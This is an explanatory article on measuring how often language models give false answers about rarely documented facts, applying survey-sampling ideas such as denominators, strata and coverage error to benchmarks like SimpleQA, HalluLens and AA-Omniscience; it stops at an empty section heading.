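# Estimating Language Model Error Rates on Rarely Documented Knowledge

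## What does an error rate on obscure facts measure?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Training it on a very large body of text leaves traces of that text in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. People ask these models factual questions much as they would consult an encyclopedia or a search engine. Some of the answers are false but often read as fluently as true ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations and have built many tests to count them.

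Most tests cover well-documented topics, where a tester can easily find the right answer to compare with. Users also ask about less documented ones, such as a regional bus company, a discontinued amplifier or the history of a village. A model's score may therefore be a poor guide to how often its users get false answers. Survey statisticians face a similar problem when they study a whole population through the part of it they can reach. Their methods can help, but only after the tester has defined exactly what the error rate measures.

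### Memory and retrieved text

A model that answers without outside help relies on what it learned in training and stored in its parameters. This works well for anything that follows a pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, where errors disappear as models grow, with a pet's birthday, which no pattern can predict. A model that didn't learn the date in training has to guess. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their co-authors, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

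The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant passages on the web or in a document collection and the model uses them to answer the question. The result then depends on the search, and Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rarely documented facts, that retrieval systems may themselves favour documents on common topics. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) tested four models with and without web search. Three made fewer errors with search and the fourth made more. Search tools have changed considerably since 2024, so the size of the effect is out of date, but an error rate still describes the whole set-up, including the instructions, and not the model alone. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) allow no tools and tell the model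 to answer only if it is confident, which presumably produces fewer guesses than asking the question without that instruction.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

An abstention is a reply in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Models often hedge, so a rule is needed to separate abstentions from errors. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of its questions asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Weghorst but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too counts as incorrect, because it contradicts the answer despite the hedge. A reply that only advises the user to look it up counts as not attempted.

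Other testers add grades. Jackson and colleagues have one for partly correct answers. If the reference value is 24.8, they grade "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) has a grade for cases where the automatic grader cannot tell whether the reply and the reference agree. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) has a separate label for questions that a model gets wrong in the original wording but right in another. That label is useful to someone studying what a model has stored, but a user who typed the original wording still got a wrong answer.

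### Three denominators

Suppose a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. The same 12 errors yield three different rates.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| questions attempted | 12 / (79 + 12) | 13% |
| questions not answered correctly | 12 / (12 + 9) | 57% |

These are close to real figures. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% must be wrong, and the other 9% are abstentions or partly correct answers.

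Each of the three rates suits a different purpose. Errors as a share of all questions give the chance that someone who asks a question will get a false answer. Errors as a share of attempts show how far a user can trust an answer the model has given. Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly show how often the model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one. A model that answered 5 of 100 questions correctly and declined the other 95 would have a perfect score on this last measure, even though it would be nearly useless.

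The term "hallucination rate" has more than one meaning. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses it for wrong answers divided by all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, and *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, uses a similar definition. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These cannot be shares of the same total, since they add up to 142%. If the 88% is a share of the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, then it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the net score of 13 that the article also reports.

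The choice of denominator can change a comparison between models. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of one test's questions correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The older model made almost three times as many errors over all questions. The error rates are much closer when only attempted questions are counted, at 54% for the newer model and 76% for the older one, because the newer model attempted fewer than half of the questions. The older model is slightly ahead on accuracy alone.

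"Error rate" without a qualifier means wrong answers divided by all questions. This rate is the user's risk of getting a wrong answer, and it is also practical because its denominator does not depend on what the model does. If 60% of queries are of one kind and 40% of another, the overall rate is 0.6 times the first kind's rate plus 0.4 times the second's. Error rates over attempted questions do not combine in this way, since a model may attempt nearly everything of one kind and little of the other. The error rate should be reported with the abstention rate, because a model can lower its errors by answering less. Conversely, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on questions without web access, the model abstained less often than its predecessor and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones, for about the same net score.

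### Four ways for a fact to be absent

Writers often describe obscure facts as "absent from common corpora", where a corpus is a body of text collected for training or study. The phrase can mean at least four things, with different consequences.

A subject may count as rarely documented because it has no Wikipedia page, which is common and easy to check. Zhao and colleagues took names of people, places, products and other entities from real conversations with chatbots and found no Wikipedia page among the sources for 52% of them. But a subject without a Wikipedia page may still be documented elsewhere. The entities in the test averaged about six usable web pages each, and a popular piece of software may be discussed in thousands of forum posts without having an encyclopedia article.

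Researchers usually use "the long tail of knowledge" to mean the many facts that each appear only a few times in the training text, although Badhe and colleagues find no agreed definition. *RPDR* (2026) offers a typical one, in which a question is long-tail if the entity it asks about appears no more often than some threshold, f(e) ≤ τ. This counts mentions of the entity, not of the fact, so a question about a famous actor's childhood piano teacher would count as common. Outsiders can seldom make this count for a commercial model. Anthropic, for example, describes its training data as a proprietary mix.

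A fact that is absent from the public web may still be written down in a parish register, a subscription database or a company's internal files. Anthropic's web crawler does not access pages that require a password or a sign-in, but Anthropic also trains on private datasets, so a fact missing from the public web may still be in the training text. Conversely, a page published last week is on the web but not in any existing model's training text.

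Finally, nobody may ever have written the fact down. Badhe and colleagues mention that tacit and procedural knowledge, which practitioners carry in their heads, is weakly represented in text. Some of it does not appear in text at all, so search cannot help. A model can still be right by inference or luck, but to grade its reply, a tester has to find a person who knows the answer.

The right remedy for an error depends on its cause. Retrieval can make up for a fact's rarity in the training data if a page exists and the search finds it. If a fact is not on the public web, the model needs access to private records or has to abstain.

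### Counting queries or counting facts

Suppose users send an assistant 1,000 queries about ten facts. One popular fact accounts for 910 of the queries, and the other nine get ten each. The assistant always answers the popular question correctly and always gets the other nine wrong. Its error rate is 9% when measured by replies, since 90 of the 1,000 are false, but 90% when measured by facts, since it gets nine of the ten wrong.

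In general, let qᵢ be the share of queries that ask for fact i, and eᵢ the probability that the model answers such a query wrongly. With N facts, the two rates are

query-weighted error rate = Σ qᵢeᵢ

fact-weighted error rate = (1/N) Σ eᵢ

The first rate minus the second equals N times the covariance of qᵢ and eᵢ across the facts. The rates are equal when a fact's popularity is uncorrelated with the model's errors. If models do worse on facts people seldom ask about, the fact-weighted rate is higher, and the gap can be as wide as in the example.

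A company that wants to know how many false answers it gives each day needs the query-weighted rate. The fact-weighted rate suits someone who wants to know how much of a field a model gets right, or who worries about the few people who ask unusual questions. However, facts do not come in natural units. Nobody can say how many facts there are about a village, so the fact-weighted rate depends on the tester's list. Zhao and colleagues count each entity once, however many users asked about it, so their results are closer to a fact-weighted rate even though the names came from real conversations.

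Rarity in text is also different from rarity in queries. A school's term dates may appear on only one web page, yet hundreds of parents may ask about them every autumn.

### Population, frame, sample and stratum

Survey statistics has standard terms for the remaining choices. The target population is the set of units that the estimate should describe, such as all factual queries that users send to an assistant in a year. The sampling frame is the list or source from which the tester draws units. Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* names the agency's own frames, including its registers of businesses and addresses. For an assistant, the frame might be a log of conversations that users have agreed to share. The sample is the set of units drawn from the frame.

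A sampling frame rarely matches its target population. Statistics Canada's teaching page *3.2 Sampling* gives the example of a survey that leaves out people in remote areas because collecting data there costs too much. This produces coverage error when the people left out differ from the rest of the population. Something similar happens in factuality testing when the tester drops a question because no source can settle the answer. Zhao and colleagues removed every entity for which their search left no usable web page.

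In a probability sample, every unit has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. Statistics Canada's *Sampling and Weighting Technical Report, Census of Population, 2016* describes such samples as preferable for drawing conclusions about a whole population, because the known chances let statisticians estimate the sampling error, which is the uncertainty that comes from examining only some of the units. Questions that a test author thought up or found interesting have no known chance of being chosen.

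A stratum is one of the non-overlapping groups into which a statistician divides a population, often to sample each one separately. Strata are useful when the quantity of interest differs between groups, and an obvious way to divide factual queries is by how well the facts are documented.

### An invented assistant

An invented assistant lets us check methods against a known truth, which isn't available for any real assistant. The target population is all the factual queries that the invented assistant's users send, divided into four strata by how well the public web documents the answer. The undocumented stratum includes answers that exist only in private or offline records and answers that nobody has written down.

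| Stratum | Share of queries | Error rate | Wrong answers per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Densely documented | 60% | 3% | 18 |
| Moderately documented | 25% | 10% | 25 |
| Sparsely documented | 10% | 35% | 35 |
| Undocumented online | 5% | 60% | 30 |
| All queries | 100% | 10.8% | 108 |

The overall rate is the average of the four error rates, each weighted by its stratum's share of queries:

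0.60 × 3% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.10 × 35% + 0.05 × 60% = 1.8% + 2.5% + 3.5% + 3.0% = 10.8%

The sparsely documented and undocumented strata make up 15% of the queries but produce 65 of the 108 errors (60%). A test with questions from the densely documented stratum alone would give an error rate of 3%. A test with equal numbers of questions from all four strata would give undocumented matters five times their real share, and so produce an error rate of 27%, the average of the four rates.

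Suppose the tester samples at random from real queries but, like most testers, can use only those whose answers appear on the web. The frame then holds 950 of every 1,000 queries and 78 of the 108 errors, so the expected result is 78/950, or 8.2%. This is 2.6 percentage points below the true rate of 10.8%, and the difference is coverage error. A larger sample from the same frame would not remove it, because the estimate would only get closer to 8.2%.

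## How do errors rise as facts get rarer?

The invented assistant's error rate rises from 3% on densely documented facts to 60% on undocumented ones. Real models also do worse on rarer facts, and researchers have measured this effect by counting how often facts appear in training text. If rarity and error rate are linked closely enough, a tester can use rarity to divide questions into strata, and perhaps to predict the error rate on facts too obscure to check.

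### Counting facts in training text

Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models' accuracy rose with the number of training documents that mentioned the entity in question. Mallen and colleagues (2023) tested models on PopQA, a set of questions about some 11,000 entities, and found that the models reliably remembered facts only about popular entities. They measured an entity's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) note in *LMEnt* that page views then became the standard measure.

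*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that LLaMA-3-8B answered 5% of questions correctly in the group with the fewest page views and 52% in the group with the most. However, wrong answers whose internal traces resemble those of correct recall became more common with popularity, rising from 1% to 14%.

Page views record what people look up, which may differ from what a model has read. Counting how often a fact appears in a model's training text requires that text to be public, and few developers publish theirs. OLMo, a family of open models, is an exception because anyone can search its main training corpus, Dolma. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, and counted the Dolma documents that mention both the subject (France) and the answer (Paris). They then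 tested copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, saved at successive points in its training, on these facts in 12 languages. In the last copy, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's count and the probability of a right answer was 0.93. Less than a tenth of the way through training, it was already 0.95.

These correlations are based on the proportion of right answers in groups of facts, and individual facts are less predictable. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model knew from those it did not. The best cut-off for English, 108 documents, classified 82% of the facts correctly, while the best for Spanish, 12 documents, classified only 60% correctly. The Arabic cut-off was 3,485 documents, yet the model gave right answers for 209 facts below it. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English,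 where the same facts are common. Lucky guesses may explain some, since many of these facts concern a continent or a religion, which have few possible answers.

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight small models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. For each fact, they counted the sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, and had the models choose the right statement from a list. The models chose correctly for 26% to 33% of facts with fewer than 1,024 such sentences and for 79% to 89% of facts with 1,024 or more. Larger models did better on the rarer facts, but size made little difference on the frequent ones.

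Gottesman and colleagues found almost the opposite in their models of up to 1 billion parameters. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones. The two studies use different cutoffs between rare and frequent facts, which may explain part of the disagreement. The tests also differ, since Gottesman's models had to produce the answer themselves.

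Questions about rare facts may also be harder in themselves, so errors caused by difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of rarity. *COMPARISONQA* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) controlled for this by asking the same multiple-choice question about a well-known entity and an obscure one of the same type. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 93.9% on the well-known entities and 85.8% on the obscure ones. The smaller Llama-3 8B, given a few worked examples, scored 75.6% and 61.0%. Rarity therefore seems to matter even when the question is the same, although the study inferred rarity from an entity's links in a knowledge base, not from how often the entity appeared in training text.

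The wording of a question also affects the error rate. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, He, He and colleagues (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model to confirm marriages between a person with at least 100,000 mentions in Dolma and one with fewer than 1,000. It confirmed 71% when the question named the famous spouse first and 45% when it named the obscure one first, a difference that a single frequency count cannot capture. All the marriages were real, so a model that always agreed would have scored 100%, but a general habit of agreeing would not explain the gap between the two orders.

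Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current assistants, though the general pattern may hold up better. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size. Among 100 open models of known date, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. The tiers are weaker evidence about rarity, because Li sorted questions into them partly by which models could answer correctly.

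### A curve for scholarly references

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and rarity in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, which has 8.6 million works in the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32.

An automatic service, SourceVerify, looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with those of real publications. Matching details raised the reference's score, and contradictory ones lowered it. The researchers multiplied this score by a relevance rating to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors handled the comparison with human raters. The service's results matched 94.4% of the human ratings, and all 17 mismatches involved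 real papers that it had failed to confirm.

The fitted curve is

quality = σ(α log₁₀P + β log₁₀S + γ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

P is the model's number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The paper does not give a unit for P, but the coefficients fit the data only if P is in billions.

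- α = 1.48 is the effect of model size. Ten times as many parameters multiply the odds, quality/(1 − quality), by e^1.48, or about 4.4.
- β = 0.46 is the effect of topic frequency. Ten times as many works multiply the odds by about 1.6, roughly the same gain as doubling the model's size.
- γ = −5.19 sets the starting level. A model with 1 billion parameters and a topic with a single work would have a predicted quality of 0.006.

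The reasoning behind the formula is that a network stores more facts than it can keep separate, so they interfere with one another. Repeating a fact in the training text strengthens its signal, and a larger model has less interference. Recall then depends on the ratio of signal to interference. Smith and colleagues offer this reasoning as motivation for the formula, not as a proof.

The fitted curve covers 384 combinations of model and topic, from 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and explains 60% of the variance in quality. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%. Within single families of models, size explains 74% to 94% of the variance, but two of the four families had only three models each, and a line often fits three points well.

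For a model with 70 billion parameters, log₁₀P is 1.845. OpenAlex has 1,222,665 works on climate change, so log₁₀S is 6.087 for that topic. It has 32 works on rural dropout prevention, so log₁₀S there is 1.505.

climate change: σ(1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 6.087 − 5.19) = σ(0.34) = 0.58

rural dropout prevention: σ(1.48 × 1.845 + 0.46 × 1.505 − 5.19) = σ(−1.77) = 0.15

The predicted quality falls by almost three quarters between the two topics. Individual models can be far from the curve, however. The curve gives the same prediction for the study's two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, but their average qualities over all topics were 0.61 and 0.45.

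The formula also suggests that a model must be much larger to score as well on a rare topic as on a common one. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the study, has 1.6 trillion parameters and scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.90 on the rural topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, though their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Either figure is more than 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro and far outside the range of the fitted data.

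The quality score gives partial credit to a real paper cited with the wrong year and to a genuine reference that is only partly relevant, so a quality of 0.15 does not mean that 85% of the references are wrong. As the researchers acknowledge, the models also selected which references to list and probably favoured those they could reproduce most accurately. When a user asks about a particular paper, the model has no such choice, so the error rate on users' questions could be higher than these scores suggest.

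Smith and colleagues state further limits of their study, which covers one kind of fact, in English, with one prompt. The number of works in OpenAlex is only a stand-in for the amount of training text, and it also reflects how many different papers there are to recall. They calculated the reported uncertainties as if the 384 combinations were independent, but many share a model or a topic, so the true uncertainties are larger. Because they observed existing models and did not vary the training text, they cannot show that frequency causes the difference.

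### How well do proxies track rarity?

A tester who cannot search a model's training text needs a proxy for how often an entity appears in it. One candidate is the number of links the entity has in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. A study by He and colleagues compared these links with mentions in Dolma for the entities in a large subset of Wikidata. The correlation between the logarithms of the two counts was only 0.291, so a linear fit on the logged counts would explain about 8% of the variance.

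Part of the disagreement may come from the Dolma counts, which were made by matching names. A search for "Buffalo" finds the city, the animal and the football team. When Gottesman and colleagues searched their own corpus for entities' names and aliases, ignoring capitalization, the share of correct matches fell to 27% as they retrieved more passages. Errors like these usually weaken a correlation, so Wikidata may be a better guide than the correlation of 0.291 implies.

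The evidence is mixed on how well page views track how often entities are mentioned in text. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.335 between page views and the frequency of names in a sample of Wikipedia articles. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with mentions in the full training text of newer OLMo models and found a rank correlation of 0.76. But they kept only the 200 rarest and the 200 most frequent entities of each type from a larger sample, which makes the correlation look stronger because even a crude proxy separates the two extremes. The correlation was 0.41 among the most frequent entities alone and 0.10 among the rarest. Page views can therefore separate famous entities from obscure ones but can hardly rank the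 obscure ones.

Another proxy is the model's perplexity, which is lower for text to which the model assigns a higher probability. A name that appears often in the training data should have lower perplexity. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.70, over 22 models, between page views and the probability that a model assigns to an entity's name. This is agreement between two proxies, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a count. Using each model's own perplexity would also sort the questions differently for each model, so two models' results for "rare facts" would not cover the same facts.

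Gottesman and colleagues found that the number of passages mentioning both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than page views, counts of either entity alone, or anything else they tried. This makes sense because some facts about famous people are rarely documented, such as who taught an actor piano. A tester of a commercial model could count these passages in a public corpus, but would have to assume that the model's training text is similar.

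### Strata built on a weak proxy

For the invented assistant, 150 of every 1,000 queries are sparsely documented or undocumented, and they produce 65 errors. The other 850 produce 43. Suppose the tester uses a weak proxy to pick out the 150 queries that look rarest, and only 60 of them belong to the poorly documented group. The correlation between the proxy's labels and the truth is then 0.29, about the same as the correlation between Wikidata and Dolma. If the misclassified queries are typical of their true groups, the error rates are as follows.

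| Stratum | Error rate with correct sorting | Error rate with the weak proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled poorly documented (150 queries) | 43% | 20% |
| Labelled well documented (850 queries) | 5% | 9% |
| All queries | 10.8% | 10.8% |

The tester would still estimate the overall error rate correctly if they sampled at random within each labelled stratum and weighted the results by each stratum's share of queries. But they would report an error rate of 20% for poorly documented facts, less than half the true figure, so errors would seem to rise much less steeply with rarity than they do.

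The tester also loses most of the benefit of stratifying, because the gap between the strata has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 11. Page views might separate famous subjects from obscure ones better than this. But the correlation is 0.10 among the rarest entities, so page views would probably fail to separate the sparsely documented stratum, where the assistant's error rate is 35%, from the undocumented one, where it is 60%.

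### Facts with a count of zero

The two published curves give different results when extended to facts that never appear in the training text. Smith's formula contains log₁₀S, which falls without limit as S approaches zero, so the predicted quality is zero for a model of any size. This is correct by definition for a topic without publications, since there are no true references to recall, but it does not imply that a model must fail on every other kind of unrecorded fact.

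Christoph and colleagues chose a formula that stays finite. For the best of their models, the probability of a right answer after x sentences is

F(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^0.12

This gives an accuracy of 12% with no sentences, 19% with one and 34% with ten. The 12% reflects multiple-choice questions, where a guess can succeed, and facts that the count missed or the model could infer. The formula also fits poorly for facts with many sentences. The model was right on 85% of facts with at least 1,024 sentences, but the curve does not reach 85% until about 2.5 million. Because the curve misses by so much where data are plentiful, its estimates are doubtful where there are no data.

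A count of zero does not prove that a fact is missing from the training data. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) searched a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for fragments of ordinary test questions. In one set of questions, 21% of the four-word sequences and 44% of the five-word sequences never occurred in the corpus, including ordinary phrases such as "asked king to send him". A search for exact wording can therefore miss a fact that the corpus states in other words. Liu's Arabic results show that a model can also learn a fact from another language.

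A model's error rate cannot be calculated from its rate of correct answers alone, even if that rate is known exactly for every level of rarity, because a model that does not know an answer can either guess or abstain. Suppose the invented assistant, which has a 60% error rate on undocumented queries, answers 12% of them correctly and abstains on the other 28%. With the same 12% correct, its error rate could range from zero, if it abstained on all the rest, to 88%, if it never abstained. A tester cannot work out the abstention rate from how often facts appear in training text, and so has to put undocumented queries to the assistant.

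### What retrieval changes

The studies that counted facts in training text tested what models remember. The number of mentions in the training text matters less when a model can retrieve documents. For example, a village bus timetable may be on only one web page, but a model that retrieves that page may still answer correctly.

Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for concepts too rare for a model to recall, but they did not test it, so testers should not use their curve to predict the errors of an assistant with search. Testers could instead group facts by what a search returns, such as several agreeing pages, one page or none.

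Search may also concentrate the remaining errors in the undocumented stratum. Suppose it halved the invented assistant's errors in the three documented strata, from 78 to 39 per 1,000 queries, and left the 30 errors on undocumented matters unchanged. The overall error rate would fall from 10.8% to 6.9%, but the undocumented stratum, which receives 5% of the queries, would account for 43% of all errors, up from 28%.

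## Which questions do factuality tests leave out?

Most factuality tests contain nothing like the invented assistant's undocumented queries, because test writers usually accept only questions whose answers are easy to look up. This usually biases the measured error rate downward. Many testers then remove the questions that models answer easily, which biases it upward.

### The coverage error formula

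Divide the target population into the queries that the sampling frame covers and those it omits. Let W be the omitted share, e₁ the error rate on covered queries and e₂ the error rate on omitted ones. The true error rate is

E = (1 − W)e₁ + We₂

A random sample from the frame estimates e₁. Subtracting the true rate gives the bias:

coverage error = e₁ − E = e₁ − (1 − W)e₁ − We₂ = W(e₁ − e₂)

The coverage error equals the share of queries the test omits, multiplied by the error rate on covered queries minus the error rate on omitted ones. If the model does worse on the omitted queries, the coverage error is negative and the test understates the model's overall error rate.

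Suppose a tester draws questions only from the invented assistant's densely and moderately documented strata. These strata contain 850 of every 1,000 queries and 43 of the 108 errors, so the tester measures an error rate of 5.1%. The test leaves out the other 150 queries, which produce 65 errors, a rate of 43.3%.

coverage error = 0.15 × (5.1% − 43.3%) = −5.7 percentage points

The true rate is 10.8%, more than twice what the test reports.

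A frame could omit half of all queries without any coverage error if the model's error rate were the same on both halves.

A tester can sometimes estimate W by checking how many real queries the test's rules would reject, but e₂ is usually unknown. Since e₂ must be between 0 and 100%, the true error rate lies between (1 − W)e₁ and (1 − W)e₁ + W, a range of width W. With 15% of queries omitted and a measured error rate of 5.1%, the true rate could be from 4.3% to 19.3%.

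### Where the questions come from

None of the six factuality tests described here is a random sample of the requests an assistant receives. SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, has 4,326 short questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced it to 1,000 questions with better-checked answers. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses questions generated from Wikipedia. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has questions in law, research, medicine and programming that call for long answers, mostly with citations. AA-Omniscience has short questions on professional subjects, and FACTS Parametric, a part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, starts from questions of wide interest to users.

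| Test | Source of the questions | Omissions that tend to lower the error rate | Choices that tend to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | AI trainers working for OpenAI | Facts without two websites as sources | No questions that all four OpenAI models handled without error |
| SimpleQA Verified | SimpleQA | The same | No questions that several leading models all answered correctly |
| HalluLens, short questions | Random Wikipedia pages | Facts outside Wikipedia | Obscure pages count as much as prominent ones |
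| AA-Omniscience | Authoritative publications on 42 topics | Facts outside such publications | Only questions that call for an expert |
| HalluHard | Legal questions, research abstracts, medical guidelines, coding tasks | Unpublished material | Detailed answers, with a source for each claim outside coding |
| FACTS Parametric | Questions of wide user interest | Facts outside Wikipedia | Only questions that five open models all missed |

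### Rules that favour documented facts

For SimpleQA, a trainer wrote a question with a single answer and gave a web page that supported it. Another trainer then had to reach the same answer independently, and their sources had to include at least two websites. This rule excludes questions about a village bus timetable published on only one page, and probably much of the invented assistant's sparsely documented stratum. Wikipedia was among the sources for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

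Wei and colleagues also required answers that would not change over time. A trainer could ask who a television character's partner was in season 13, but not who the partner is now. This keeps the test usable for years, but it leaves out opening hours, prices and current office-holders, which people often need to know. It is less clear which way this biases the results, because a model without search may have outdated information, while a model with search may find the current answer easily.

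Haas and colleagues started from SimpleQA and removed near-duplicates, since 119 of its questions asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. They then dropped 809 of the remaining 2,664 questions because the publishers of the source pages had restricted AI companies' use of their sites. They note that the answer to a niche question may be on very few websites, so one publisher's restrictions can remove a fact from the test.

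The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose only from 54.4 to 55.0 when the rule removed the 809 questions, which were 30.4% of the total. This score is an average of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones, and it is close to plain accuracy because the model attempts nearly everything. According to the coverage error formula, the model therefore scored about 2 points lower on the removed questions than on the rest. But all of these questions had already passed SimpleQA's two-website rule, so the calculation cannot show how models do on less documented facts.

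HalluLens uses only Wikipedia because Bang and colleagues wanted to catch models contradicting their training data, which they assume includes Wikipedia. They sorted 44,754 pages into ten groups by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a page from the others, and picked 500 pages at random from each group. A language model then wrote one question about a random section of each page. Every model tested gave fewer correct answers about the less central pages.

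HalluLens also has 250 questions that require an answer of at least a paragraph. For these, it leaves out the five least central groups of Wikipedia pages, because models would decline so many questions about long-tail knowledge that there would be little text to check. The results therefore don't measure the accuracy of long answers about Wikipedia's more obscure subjects or subjects without a page.

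AA-Omniscience draws its questions from sources beyond Wikipedia, but only from official documentation and well-recognised publications. Jackson and colleagues chose fields that together account for 44% of US wages, including law, health and software engineering. They had a program generate the questions and remove or reword those that were ambiguous or depended on one particular document. For example, it removed a question about when a programming language's documentation was last modified. Such a test would be unlikely to include a question about a discontinued amplifier or a local club.

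The research questions in HalluHard are a partial exception to the preference for prominent sources. Fan and colleagues based half of them on papers with more than 1,000 citations and half on papers with 5 to 30, which they call niche. But even the niche papers all have public abstracts and have been cited at least five times.

Factuality tests can also be limited by language. Bang and colleagues designed HalluLens for English, and Artificial Analysis describes the suite that includes its AA-Omniscience test as English-language. If many of an assistant's users write in other languages, leaving out their queries may be a much larger omission than leaving out undocumented facts.

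### Questions chosen for difficulty

A test on which every model scores 99% cannot show which model is better, so test builders look for questions that models get wrong. The trainers who wrote SimpleQA's questions saw replies from four OpenAI models closely related to GPT-4o as they worked, and could keep a question only if at least one reply was incorrect. GPT-4o then got 61% of the final questions wrong. That figure does not estimate how often GPT-4o misinformed its users, because the trainers had discarded the questions that all four models answered correctly.

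Wei and colleagues checked whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model not used to select the questions, answered 29% correctly, got 36% wrong and declined the rest. The questions were evidently hard for other models too, but this does not show how often users ask questions this hard.

FACTS Parametric started with questions closer to real use, based on users' interests, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. It then selected the least frequent topics, kept only questions with an answer in Wikipedia and discarded any question that at least one of five open models answered correctly. Those five models would therefore score close to zero on the 2,104 questions that remain. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 76% correctly and declined 1%, so it got about 22% wrong. That error rate applies only to the small part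 of the original questions that passed the filters.

Suppose a tester does the same to the invented assistant, starting with the 850 well-documented queries in every 1,000 and discarding those an older model answers correctly. If 100 queries remain and the assistant gets 35 wrong, the measured error rate is 35%, more than three times the true rate. The difference has two parts.

| Source of bias | Calculation | Effect in percentage points |
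|---|---|---|
| Selection for difficulty | 35% − 5.1% | +29.9 |
| Coverage error | 5.1% − 10.8% | −5.7 |
| Total | 35% − 10.8% | +24.2 |

The two biases push the estimate in opposite directions, but they needn't be the same size. Someone who knew only the 35% figure couldn't tell how much each bias affected it, or even whether it was too high or too low.

SimpleQA Verified shows how much a score depends on the test's design. Removing faulty questions and accepting close numerical answers made the test easier, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score reached 58.4. Haas and colleagues wanted to leave room for future models to improve, so they dropped 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6. Models with search tools scored nearly perfectly, so even these difficult questions are mostly easy for an assistant that can look things up.

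HalluLens produced high error rates without any such filter. GPT-4o declined 4% of the short questions and got 45% of the rest wrong, or 43% of the total. The error rates are probably high because the questions come from random Wikipedia pages, which are usually about things few people ask about. The result is therefore closer to a fact-weighted error rate than to a query-weighted one.

Much of HalluHard's difficulty comes from requiring the model to cite a source for its factual claims, which applies to all but the coding questions. A claim fails if the source does not exist or does not support it. The subject itself can be well documented. One research question is about how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations, which any textbook on the subject covers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an average failure rate of 60% without web search and 30% with it.

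On the research questions, search reduced the share of that model's claims that referred to missing or wrong sources from 39% to 7%. The share of claims that the source did not support fell from 84% to 30%. One answer can contain many claims, so these figures cannot be compared with the share of questions that a model gets wrong.

### Why AA-Omniscience scores fell

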